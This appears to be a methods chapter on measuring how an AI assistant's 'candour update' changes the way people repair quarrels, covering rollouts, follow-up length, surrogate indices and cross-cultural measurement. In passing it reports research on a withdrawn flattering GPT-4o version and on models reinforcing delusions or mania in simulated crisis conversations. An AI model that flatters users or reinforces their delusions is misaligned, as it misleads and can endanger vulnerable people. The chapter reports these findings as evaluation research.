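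This estimate matters for the candour update mainly because it includes the effects students had on each other. Earlier experiments had paid scattered individuals to use less social media while their friends kept using it as usual. At the colleges, large numbers of students joined at about the same time, and their beliefs about their peers changed too, including how much they thought other students drank. A holdback within a college would have missed much of the effect students had on each other, because the students without Facebook were also living among students who had it.

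An AI company can improve on Facebook's rollout by choosing the order of regions at random, which makes parallel trends much more plausible. It also has to leave enough time between stages, because the comparison ends when the last region gets the update. Change.org delayed its writing tool in Australia by eleven weeks, which was long enough to see whether petitions attracted comments, but a change in how people treat apologies might take much longer.

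### Looking for a break at the release date

If the company releases the update everywhere on the same day, it can still compare people with their own past. An interrupted time series tracks a measure before and after a dated event to see whether its level or slope changes. Suppose repair rises by 0.2 points a month in the year before the update, from 30% to 32.4%, and is at 34.6% six months after it. If the earlier trend had continued, repair would have reached 33.6%, so the estimated effect is one point. But if repair would otherwise have levelled off at 32.4%, the true effect is 2.2 points, and if it was about to rise faster anyway, the update may have had no effect. Collecting more data later can't resolve this, because everyone already has the update by then.

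Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, used a simplified version of this method on 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and November 2025. Software identified recurring features of the posts, such as using ChatGPT for therapy or feeling attached to it, and a language model labelled the posts that had them. For each feature, the researchers modelled the share of posts on day *t* as

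λ(*t*) = β₀ + Σ γⱼ max(0, *t* − τⱼ),

where β₀ is the starting level, τⱼ is the date of one of twelve major OpenAI releases, and γⱼ is the change in slope on that date. The result is a line that can bend at each release.

The trend lines for therapy and attachment both bent upwards on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT‑4o. Dai and colleagues also built a monitoring method that uses only the data available at the time. They found that it could have raised an alarm about therapy posts as early as 29 October 2024, almost six months before the flattering GPT‑4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw.

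Dai and colleagues say they are not making a formal causal claim, though the timing is striking. They assume that a feature's share would stay roughly constant if nothing affected it. The trend in their model can bend only at release dates, so the model would attribute a change that began a few weeks before or after a release to that release. OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in April 2024 and released a more advanced voice mode at the end of July. Either could have made the assistant feel more like a companion.

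The trend also does not show the same individuals becoming more attached, because at least half of the 89,346 authors posted only once. And people post about what seems worth mentioning. Posts about programming became less common over the three years, perhaps because using ChatGPT for code became routine. Posts about therapy may have become more common because more people used ChatGPT that way, or because people felt freer to say so.

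A series of posts may therefore be useful for noticing an effect nobody expected, but a rise or fall in posts about apologies would be weak evidence about how often people apologise.

Comparing the series with one that the event should affect less can help separate the event's effect from an existing trend. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) makes this comparison to test whether people stopped asking each other for help once they could ask a model. After ChatGPT's launch, monthly posts in communities whose questions a model can answer directly rose by 5.1% relative to control communities. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%, so there may have been no change, but a large decline is unlikely.

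Earlier research had reported falls of 8.3% in Reddit advice communities and 25% on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions. The sites may have differed, but two studies of Reddit can also disagree because they chose different comparisons. Posting in one group of communities had been declining since 2019, years before ChatGPT existed, and in a simple before-and-after average that decline would have looked like an effect of ChatGPT. The control communities must have included ChatGPT users too, so the study compares more exposed communities with less exposed ones, not with a world without ChatGPT.

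### Breaks at several versions

Similar breaks at several versions are less likely to be a coincidence than a single break. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for such repeated breaks because they suspect that assistants learn opinions from users, repeat them back and gradually narrow the range of ideas. In the extreme case, which they call lock-in, a whole population settles on a false belief.

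They used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a website offering access to OpenAI's models. Software extracted the concepts people mentioned, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and picked out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. The main measure of diversity was

D = 1 − log(E[*N*/*n*]) / log *N*,

where *N* is the number of concepts in the whole tree, *n* is the number in the smallest branch that contains both members of a random pair, and E is the average over pairs. D is 1 if people's concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all identical.

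Qiu and colleagues then tested for a kink, a sudden change in the slope of diversity, whenever the website switched to a new version of GPT‑3.5 or GPT‑4. They reasoned that other influences mostly change smoothly and so wouldn't produce one. On the main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could test. Over the whole year, though, diversity fell in conversations with GPT‑4 but rose in those with GPT‑3.5. In another analysis, which covered the most active 1% of users and allowed for individual differences, all six estimates were negative but only two were statistically significant.

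A kink could also appear because a new version attracted different people or different tasks. Even if the new version did change what people typed, training on users' opinions may not be the cause, since versions differ in many other ways. People may also type about a narrower range of subjects without holding a narrower range of beliefs. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occur.

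In their mathematical model, a small trial can miss a problem that appears at full release. An AI and *N* − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives weight λ₁ to each user's belief, and each user gives weight λ₂ to the AI's. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, everyone eventually finds the right answer. If it is above 1, they become confident in a wrong one, because each user's belief comes back through the AI and counts again as new evidence. When both weights are 0.1, the threshold is 100 users, so a trial with 50 users would show no problem, but a release to 200 would leave them all confident in a wrong answer.

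The tipping point is not a forecast, because the model leaves out conversations between users and people may give an AI less weight when it speaks for a larger crowd. But it illustrates how a population effect can be entirely absent from a small trial.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) extended the comparison to releases by several companies, using 668,063 Reddit posts. The share of negative posts fell by an average of 4.4 points after Anthropic's releases and rose by 16 points after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model. These figures describe opinions of the assistants, so they cannot show whether anyone behaved better. Researchers could use the same design with repair as the outcome if they had been measuring it before each release.

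### Whether people follow the versions

Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, proposes a more demanding test for changes in language, called version tracking. If a new version of a model uses a word much more or less than the previous one did, people's use of the word should later move in the same direction, and more so among people with greater exposure to the model. Finding that people's usage consistently changed before the model's did, or that exposed groups did not change at all, would count against the idea.

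There is some evidence that people pick up words from AI. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words of unscripted podcast conversation from before and after 2022. They used speech because a written text may contain AI output. Twenty words that language models overuse became about 23% more common on a weighted average, although six of them became less common. Synonyms of the twenty words increased by only about 3%, which is compatible with no change. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the increase or the words were already spreading.

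Even a promising pattern can be hard to interpret, as the word "delve" shows. Early GPT models used it heavily and later versions much less. People used it more after ChatGPT's release and then, in several kinds of podcast, less again. It looks as if people's usage followed the model versions, but Han points out that "delve" was becoming known as a sign of AI writing at about the same time, so speakers may have avoided it on purpose. The same could happen with candour. If "How would she tell the story?" becomes known as a question chatbots ask, people may stop asking it.

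Han also warns that people can adopt the same words without coming to think alike, so a study of the candour update would have to track repair itself. Suppose that in the year after the release, repair rises by 5 points in towns where 60% of people use the assistant and by 3 points in towns where 20% do. A 40-point difference in use then goes with a 2-point difference in the increase in repair. If the relationship is linear and use causes the difference, use accounts for 3 of the 5 points in the first group of towns and 1 of the 3 points in the second.

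That leaves 2 points in both. They may come from a change in norms that the update caused everywhere or from something unrelated, and the comparison cannot show which. Use may not have caused the rest either, since towns with many users may be younger or richer. The case would be stronger if a later version were less candid and repair then fell most in the towns with the most users.

### Bans, outages and the withdrawal of GPT‑4o

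Sometimes an outside event takes an assistant away from one population but not others. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports a large but brief fall in output, which it attributes to Italians looking for and finding ways around the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) also notes that programmers could evade the ban immediately, though some complained online that it had disrupted their daily work.

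*Beyond Code* (2025) explains that evasion makes the effect of a ban look smaller. The use of rival assistants dilutes the result of a trial in the same way. All three studies are about work, not about how people treat each other. A ban also removes the whole assistant, so it shows little about one version's values.

Some online communities have chosen to ban AI-generated content. According to *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026), members of Stack Exchange communities asked 13% more questions after a ban, but the share of questions that received an accepted answer in the expected time fell by 3.3 percentage points. A ban applies to everyone in a community, so these figures can include members' effects on each other. But the communities chose their own rules, and those that banned AI may have been changing in other ways.

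OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT‑4o in August 2025 comes closer to a value change, because it replaced one model with another. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the switch as a natural experiment and compares reactions across cultures in the first 48 hours. Like Lai's work on the #keep4o protest, it is about how users felt about losing the model. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether users treated other people differently afterwards.

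*Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT‑4o for paying users after withdrawing it. Researchers who were already following people's conflicts could have compared changes in repair between paying and free users. The comparison would have been rough, since people who pay for an assistant may use it differently, and a few days without the old model is very little time for a difference in conduct to appear. Outages have the same limitation, as most last only hours, and there appears to be no published study of how people treat each other during one.

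### What a simultaneous release puts out of reach

After a simultaneous worldwide release, a holdback can still show what the update does for an individual user in the changed society. A sudden jump in repair on the release date would also be informative, if researchers had been measuring repair beforehand, and so would a larger change where more people use the assistant. But some population effects would be impossible to distinguish from an unrelated worldwide trend:

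- a shift in norms that affects users, the holdback and people without the assistant equally
- a slow change with no break at the release date, such as a gradual loss of practice in settling quarrels without help
- an effect that needs almost everyone to have the update, such as a general suspicion of apologies

Collecting more data wouldn't solve this problem. The whole world has become a single cluster, and no other world kept the old version.

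The company could later withdraw the update from some regions, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. This comparison would be fair, but it would measure the effect of withdrawing the update rather than the effect of releasing it. Someone who has learned to ask about his sister's side of a dispute may keep doing so after the assistant stops prompting him. Repair would then stay high in the regions that lost the update, and the withdrawal would appear to have no effect even if the release had had a large one.

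## How long to follow people

The draft preregistration provisionally allows users a month to repair the damage. The company can't infer from an apology in January how the brother will treat his sister in December, after he has taken several more quarrels to the assistant.

Researchers have to choose how long to wait after a quarrel and how long to keep studying people who use the new version. A month may be enough to see whether the brother apologises for revealing the debts. But to find out whether the assistant still influences him after a year, they also have to look at the month after each later quarrel.

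### Four courses an effect can take

The invented figures below show the change in repair, in percentage points, at different times after a user gets the candour update.

| Course of the effect | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty wears off | +6 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Annoyance gives way to benefit | −1 | +3 | +5 | +5 |
| Independent judgement weakens | +6 | +5 | +2 | −3 |
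| Norms move | 0 | 0 | +1 | +5 |

After one month, an update that eventually does harm looks as good as one whose benefit fades, and the two updates with the best long-term results look useless.

The effect of the change may fade as its novelty wears off. The brother may think hard about the assistant's questions the first few times, then answer them by rote or learn which details to leave out. Sigerson and colleagues report that badges at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but by only 2.5% later. Much of the novelty may pass within days on platforms that people open every day, but serious quarrels are rarer. Someone who has one every six weeks needs about six months to have four, so researchers should follow users for at least that long to check for fading.

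Users may dislike a change at first and benefit from it later. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but more than a comparison group after three months. Facebook users who received only relevant notifications spent less time on Facebook at first and more after a year. Similarly, a user who resents being told he was at fault may change his mind later. The minimum follow-up is again six months, though a year would be safer. Unless there are signs of serious harm, the company shouldn't withdraw the update because of poor results in the first month.

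Such reversals seem to be rare. Most of the experts at the workshop behind Sigerson and colleagues' paper were not very worried about them, and Microsoft once reported that it could not find any experiment in which a significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction. But the experts named changes to content quality as one exception, and candour resembles content quality. Their evidence is also mostly about activity and revenue, and platforms tend to stop experiments with very large effects early, so the long experiments are not a representative sample.

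**Independent judgement may weaken.** If the assistant always asks whether a secret was told in confidence, the brother may stop asking himself. His conduct would not show this while he still has the assistant. Suppose repair stays at 42% among users of the new version, but during two weeks without AI advice it falls from 38% after one month of use to 31% after twelve. The measurement plan includes one such two-week period, and researchers should repeat it after six and twelve months with users of both versions.

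In an experiment on its search engine, Bing, Microsoft deliberately made the results less relevant. Users at first put more effort into refining their searches, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Anyone who counted searches in the first weeks could have mistaken the extra effort for enthusiasm. These users lost confidence in a product rather than in their own judgement, so we can't infer from the experiment how long it would take people to lose confidence in their judgement. It seems that researchers should follow people for at least a year.

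Researchers can't detect a change in norms across a whole society by holding back individual users, however long the study runs, so they would have to keep some towns on the old version for years. Listeners in Paluck's study in Rwanda reported different norms after a year, but they had heard the programme together every month. Nobody knows whether private conversations with an assistant would have a similar effect, or how long that would take. Two or three years is a guess, and few companies would wait that long.

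### How far existing trials reach

Trials of AI assistants are much shorter than this. At one extreme, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, asked people how happy they were immediately after five-minute chats. They were happier than people who had written in a journal about the same topics, especially painful ones such as guilt. This is useful for studying mood, but someone who leaves a chat feeling less guilty may also be less inclined to apologise. Teng and colleagues went back to their participants after two weeks, and the AI Security Institute did so after two to three weeks.

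The best-known longer trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. They had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics, then measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

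The assigned conditions made no significant difference to these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in. Because the amount of use wasn't randomly assigned, this doesn't show that heavy use harmed them. People who are already lonely or struggling may use a chatbot more.

The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that the modes had the same effect. With about 327 people on each of the three modes, a simple comparison of two modes would usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's starting scores helps, but Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival at colleges had an effect of only 0.085 standard deviations. Everyone in the trial also used a chatbot, so it could not compare using one with using none. And a gradual loss of independence could easily take more than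 four weeks.

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a slightly longer trial, reported in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to either a well-being app with a chatbot or a waiting list. The students answered surveys at the start and after two, four and six weeks. Those with the app reported more positive mood than those on the waiting list at week 4 (by 0.23 standard deviations) and at week 6 (by 0.33). A trial that stopped after two weeks might have missed this difference.

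Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and another advises it and owns shares. The students on the waiting list were given nothing in place of the app, so some of the benefit may have come from the attention or from expecting to feel better. The researchers also detected no effect on depression, anxiety or stress. The trial is still a useful example of measuring people repeatedly, since the gap between the groups was still widening when it ended, and six weeks of data can't show where it would have levelled off.

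Other researchers have followed people for longer, but only after a single conversation. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT‑4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against their own version of it. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Dollman (2025) notes in *Debunkbot Analysis*, an outside reanalysis, that belief in conspiracy theories the participants had not chosen to discuss also fell.

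Later work supports the immediate effect. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 people, summarised in ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, it made no difference whether participants thought they were talking to a human or an AI. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a reduction in beliefs deeply tied to prejudice. In another follow-up, described in Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, people who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's use of evidence. But much of this work comes from the original team, as shown by its list of papers, Rand, Pennycook and Costello's *Human-AI dialogue research*.

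An effect that lasts two months may also fade within a year. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on policy questions, most of the AI's effect had gone after five to ten months. The subjects differ, since someone who learns that a claim is false has a reason not to believe it again, whereas people can return to an old opinion on policy without making a mistake. A quarrel involves both facts and opinions. The brother may always remember that his sister told him about the debts in confidence, but slowly come to think that it didn't matter much.

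None of these follow-ups shows what repeated use would do. The candour update is there every time the brother asks for advice, so its effect can build up even if the effect of each conversation fades. Suppose that one candid conversation makes him 4 percentage points more likely to make amends in his next quarrel, and that half of this wears off each month. After a single conversation, the effect would be 4 points, then 2, then 1. With a new conversation every month, it would be 4, then 6, then 7, and would approach

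4 / (1 − 0.5) = 8 points.

A study of a single conversation would correctly find that its effect had nearly vanished after a few months, but the update would keep affecting a person for as long as they used the AI. The same is true of harmful effects.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A company that won't wait a year can try to predict the result. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into a forecast of a later outcome. The method needs two sets of data. The first is a randomised experiment with the early measures but no late outcome. The second is older data on people whose early measures and late outcome are both known. The surrogate index is the average late outcome in the older data among people with given early measures and background:

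index(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*].

*Y* is the late outcome, *S* stands for the early measures and *X* for characteristics that people had before the experiment, such as age. Researchers calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-term effect is then

average index with the new version − average index with the old version.

If the relationships are linear, this amounts to multiplying the update's effect on each early measure by that measure's weight in the older data, then adding the results. Suppose the late outcome is whether the two people are on good terms after a year. In the older data, with other things equal, this is 30 percentage points more likely if the user acknowledged the wrong within a month, and 20 points more likely if the two were in regular contact by then. In the experiment, the candour update raises acknowledgement from 36% to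 42% and regular contact by 4 points. The predicted effect after a year is

6 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.20 = 2.6 points.

This prediction is correct only under three assumptions. The first is that the experiment compares similar people, which random assignment ensures. Under the surrogacy assumption, the update affects the late outcome only through the early measures, and no hidden factor links those measures to the outcome. Under the comparability assumption, people with the same early measures and background have the same average late outcome in the experiment as in the older data.

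Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment at four sites in California, where researchers had tracked people's employment for nine years. They set aside the late outcomes at one site, Riverside, and used the other three sites as the older data. Their estimate from the first six quarters of data came close to the actual nine-year effect in Riverside, with standard errors 35% smaller than those of an estimate using the actual long-term outcomes.

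Businesses have also had some success predicting long-term results from early data. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates made from the second month onwards were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study at Netflix, compared predictions after two weeks with results after two months. Of the changes Netflix would have approved using the index, 79% also succeeded at two months, but it would have approved only 65% of the changes that succeeded.

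Sigerson and colleagues cite a figure that sounds much better, from a Netflix analysis of 200 tests in which launch decisions at two weeks and two months agreed 95% of the time. The two figures are compatible if successes are rare. If 10 of every 100 changes succeed at two months, the index misses 3.5 of them and wrongly approves about 1.7 others. The decisions then agree in about 95 cases, even though the company has lost about a third of its successes.

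### Why a new moral influence may break the link

Athey and colleagues use advertising to illustrate one danger. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in buying, so clicks predicted sales. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people who have no interest in the product, so a forecast based on the old relationship between clicks and sales will be too high.

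The same could happen with apologies. In the older data, most people who acknowledged a wrong had presumably come to see it for themselves. With the candour update, some will acknowledge one because the assistant has just told them to, and their families may find these apologies less sincere. Suppose an acknowledgement made under the new version raises the chance of being on good terms after a year by only 20 points, instead of 30. Acknowledgements then contribute 0.36 × 30 = 10.8 points under the old version and 0.42 × 20 = 8.4 under the new one, a fall of 2.4. More regular contact still adds 0.8, so the true effect is −1.6 points, whereas the index predicted +2.6.

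Every early measure improved, but the late outcome got worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and it resembles the earlier calculation in which approval rose while repair fell. Athey and colleagues recommend using several early measures to reduce the risk. For the candour update, these might include whether the user could explain what he did wrong and whether the counterpart thought his apology was sincere. These measures help only if they capture how the new apologies differ from the old ones.

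The older link may also have been misleading from the start. Conscientious people are more likely both to apologise and to look after their relationships for the rest of the year, so part of the 30 points would have been there without any apology. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), ignoring such hidden factors leads researchers to overestimate long-term effects. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment at the radio service Pandora in which predictions from non-experimental data sometimes had the wrong sign. Newer methods, such as the one in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), are designed to allow for hidden factors.

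Even without these problems, an update that stays in place violates the surrogacy assumption, because the brother's conduct in the first month can't reflect what the assistant will say to him in the seventh. An index built from first-month measures is better suited to a training course, which ends, than to an assistant that keeps giving advice.

The company could not discover any of this from the two sets of data alone. Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions, taken together, cannot be tested when the late outcome is unknown for everyone in the experiment. They suggest building a library of indices that were accurate in earlier studies of the same kind. Most experts at the workshop agreed that an index works well only within one class of experiment. No such library seems to exist for value changes, because nobody has followed enough of them.

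For the first few value changes, the company should treat the index as a provisional forecast and keep following people to check it. The index may not need to be elaborate. The experts found that an early measurement of the outcome is often hard to beat as a predictor, so repair after one month might predict repair after twelve about as well as any combination of measures.

### When the next version arrives first

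Even if researchers can follow people for a year, the assistant may change during that time. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT‑4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model the previous May. That is about one every ten weeks, and one of them, the flattering version of April 2025, lasted only days. Someone who used ChatGPT throughout that year got advice from several versions, so if researchers had found him kinder to his sister at the end, they could not have attributed the change to any one of them.

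A one-month outcome fits between releases at this pace, but a six-month outcome does not. The company can respond in three ways.

A study can freeze both versions for a panel of volunteers. One group keeps the candid version for a year and another keeps the old one, and neither version changes except for urgent safety fixes. Researchers can then trace a slow effect, such as a loss of independent judgement, to a particular difference between the two versions. But people tire of an ageing product, and if 5% of the panel leave each month, only 54% remain after a year (0.95¹²). The result also applies to a version that the public stopped using months ago.

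Researchers log which version of the AI each account had on each date and relate this to the person's later conduct. If everyone switches on the same day, the log adds no information beyond the date, so the company has to vary the histories at random. If a random half of the participants skips each of five updates, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible histories. This assumes that each update can be left out without affecting the others, which may require extra versions of the model.

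Suppose 64,000 people at fault take part, 2,000 with each history of updates, and the repair rate is about 30%. If the effects of the updates add up, researchers can compare the 32,000 people who got a given update with the 32,000 who didn't, and reliably detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. But if an update that adds candour works only in users who had an earlier, warmer update, researchers may need to compare particular histories, with 2,000 people on each side. They could then reliably detect only differences of about 4 percentage points or more.

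As in any randomised trial, researchers should compare people by the versions they were offered, not by how much they used them.

The company could test a lasting policy instead of a single version of the assistant. Under one such policy, whenever the user seems to be at fault, the assistant would ask about the other person's side and tell the user that they seem to be at fault. The company would have to build every release with and without this rule for a year, as it would for a long holdback, and keep each participant in the same group throughout. Researchers could then measure the effect of a year of candour as the company actually delivered it.

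Year-long studies can't show which release did the most good, and they have to check that the difference between versions lasted. Suppose the candid versions tell 80% of users who are at fault that they are, while the others tell 20%. Later training might make the others franker, so that they reach 60% by autumn while the candid versions stay at 80%. The gap would have shrunk from 60 points to 20, and a small effect over the year could mean either that candour doesn't work or that there was little difference left to test. The weekly test conversations would show which is more plausible.

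When an outcome takes a year to appear, it is usually best to evaluate the policy, such as training assistants to be candid, because the company still has to decide whether to continue it, whereas it won't go back to the model it deployed a year earlier. A small panel of people kept on one frozen model is still worth having to study slow changes in judgement. Comparing people's update histories is most useful when the company can't build two versions of every release but can delay updates for a random group.

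The company will want an answer before the year is over, but checking the results several times raises the risk of a false positive. If the update had no effect, four independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would have about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of producing at least one. The chance would be lower in practice because the same people take part each time, but it would still be above 5%, so a company that could choose which date to report would have an advantage.

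The preregistration should therefore specify when the policy will be judged. After one month, the company could provisionally decide to release the new policy, then require it to meet the same limits on repair and unwarranted apologies after twelve months. Requiring both results makes a false success less likely. The company would also have to keep some people on the old policy for the full year, even if the first month's results look excellent.

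## Reaching a verdict across groups and cultures

Suppose the candour update has met its targets. At both one and twelve months, users at fault make amends six points more often than they would with the old version, and wronged users apologise no more often than before. The company wants to announce that the update made people behave better. But the six points are an average across people in very different families and countries, and an average can rise while some of those people are seriously harmed.

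### People the average hides

Suppose a woman whose husband hits her tells the assistant about their latest quarrel but leaves out the violence, and the new version asks how he would tell the story. If the question persuades her to go back to him, the trial records at most one more unwarranted apology among thousands of wronged users.

A trial large enough to measure repair may not contain any case like this. If a harm affects a share *p* of people, the chance of seeing no case among *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A trial of 5,000 people that finds no case therefore can't rule out a rate of 3 in 5,000. If 20 million people take their quarrels to the assistant, 12,000 of them would be harmed at that rate.

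Researchers can look for dangerous answers without waiting for someone to get hurt. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published a test of how 77 AI model variants respond to people in a mental health crisis. The test simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 157 artificial users, many of them deliberately difficult cases. Automated judges scored the answers for 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with over 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT‑4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. But recent models would still help with creative writing when the details suggested the user was writing about their own suicide.

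These percentages let us compare two versions on the same hard cases, which ordinary use never does. They describe only answers to those cases, so they don't measure how many real people came to harm. For the candour update, some simulated users would mention the violence at once, some only in their fifth message, and some never. If the new version sends these users back to a dangerous partner more often than the old version did, the company has reason to stop the release, regardless of how average repair changed.

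An average can also combine opposite effects. Suppose three quarters of users live in countries where the update raises repair by 8 points, and a quarter live in countries where it lowers repair by 4. The average effect is

0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 4 = +5 points.

This might happen if families in the second group of countries usually make peace through an uncle or a favour, and naming the offence aloud humiliates everyone. An assistant that urges the brother to say plainly what he did would then prolong the quarrel. This explanation is a guess, but a trial could test it.

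Such a trial needs about four times as many people to detect a difference in effect between two countries as to detect an average effect of the same size, assuming each country supplies half the participants. Each country's estimate uses only half the participants, and the difference includes the errors in both estimates. About 1,000 users at fault per arm are enough to detect a six-point average effect, so detecting a six-point difference between the two countries takes about 4,000 per arm.

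If researchers tested 50 countries separately at the 5% level, about two or three would look like exceptions by chance. Researchers should therefore name a few groups in the preregistration, say why the update might affect them differently, and treat any other exception as a hypothesis to test in the next study.

### Becoming more alike

Even if everyone gains, people may end up with fewer ways of dealing with each other. The table gives invented figures for how people in two countries try to settle a quarrel.

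| | Speak openly | Go through a relative | Do a favour | Let time pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, old version | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Country B, old version | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Both countries, new version | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

One measure of diversity is the chance that two people picked at random would act differently. If *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares choosing method *i* in the groups they come from, this chance is

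1 − Σ *pᵢqᵢ*.

The chance that two people from the same country differ rises from 48% to 58%, while the chance for one person from each country falls from 84% to 58%. A study of either country alone would report that the update had made people more varied, although the two countries had become identical.

Something similar has happened in writing. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment in which 118 people from India and the United States did writing tasks rooted in their own cultures. With AI suggestions, the Indian participants' writing moved towards Western styles, and the Americans gained more efficiency than the Indians did. The studies of Change.org petitions and WildChat conversations also found signs of growing similarity. But none of these studies measured how people treat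 each other, so they don't show whether advice about quarrels has the same effect.

On Anderson's account, a loss of variety matters because people discover better ways of living partly by trying different ones. If families everywhere settle quarrels as one assistant recommends, nobody will find out whether another way, such as asking an uncle to settle them, works better. But some losses of variety are moral improvements, such as when fewer people think a husband may hit his wife, even though a diversity index falls. Researchers should therefore report which practices became rarer and ask the people who gave them up whether they miss them.

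This takes little effort to measure if the follow-up asks both how people tried to settle the quarrel and whether they succeeded. Researchers can then calculate the index separately for users of each version, though spillover may make the difference look smaller than it is.

### Whether a scale means the same in two languages

If repair appears to fall in a country, the questionnaire may be missing some of it. The measurement plan counts repair only if the user acknowledged the particular wrong to the other person. If a brother makes peace with his sister by mending her roof, and both understand why he came without either of them mentioning the wrong, the plan doesn't count it. Before translating any questions, researchers need to ask people in each society what counts as putting things right.

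A common safeguard is to have one person translate a question and another translate it back without seeing the original. This catches plain mistakes but can miss differences in connotation, for instance if the only available word for "apologise" suggests grovelling. Researchers should therefore also ask people to explain the question in their own words.

They can then test the scale statistically, if it contains several questions about the same thing. A standard model treats a person's answer to one question as

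*y* = τ + λη + ε.

Here η is what the researchers want to measure, such as how far the quarrel has healed. The slope λ is how strongly answers respond to η, τ is the answer people give when η is zero, and ε is random error. Researchers fit the model to both languages twice, first letting the slopes differ and then forcing them to be equal. If the equal-slope model fits clearly worse, the question does not work the same way in both languages. They then repeat the test for τ.

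An unequal slope would distort the comparison between countries. Suppose the update improves η by one unit in both countries, but λ is 1 in English and 0.5 in the translation. Scores rise by 1 point in one country and half a point in the other, and the company wrongly concludes that candour works half as well in the second. A difference in τ does less damage, because it disappears when researchers compare two versions within one language:

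(τ + λη_new) − (τ + λη_old) = λ(η_new − η_old).

It remains if the update changes τ by changing what users count as healed. The update is less likely to affect the counterpart's answers in this way, unless she also uses the new version.

The test compares questions with one another, so it can't detect a fault that all of them share. To check for such a fault, researchers can randomly assign bilingual people to one language version of the questionnaire, or ask people in both countries to rate the same short stories about quarrels. Bilingual people may be unusual, and people may read the stories differently, but a large gap in either check would be a reason not to compare the countries.

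The judgment of who was at fault needs a similar check. Readers from both societies should classify the same sample of conflicts, and the comparison between countries should use the conflicts that both groups classify the same way.

### How much each outcome counts

Even with a sound scale, evaluators must still decide how to weigh a gain in one outcome against a loss in another. Suppose the trial had instead found that, among a million users in a conflict, half of them at fault and half wronged, the new version led to 20,000 more repairs, 5,000 more unwarranted apologies and 100 more cases of serious harm. Repair would have risen by 4 percentage points and unwarranted apologies by 1, so with a large enough sample the update would meet the preregistered claim.

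Let *a* be the number of repairs that one unwarranted apology cancels out, and *b* the number that one case of serious harm cancels out. The net benefit, counted in repairs, is

20,000 − 5,000*a* − 100*b*.

| *a* | *b* | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +14,000 |
| 2 | 50 | +5,000 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 150 | −5,000 |

Publishing the break-even point is more informative than publishing a single total. If *a* is 2, the update does more good than harm only for someone who thinks one case of serious harm matters less than 100 repaired quarrels. Others will think no number of apologies makes up for sending one woman back to a violent man, and for them *b* has no upper limit.

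Before the results arrive, researchers should collect weights from people with different stakes, including counterparts, people who accept blame too readily and people from each society in the trial. If the net benefit is positive under every group's weights, the verdict doesn't depend on whose values the company adopted. If it is positive under some groups' weights and negative under others', the company should report which groups would reject the update.

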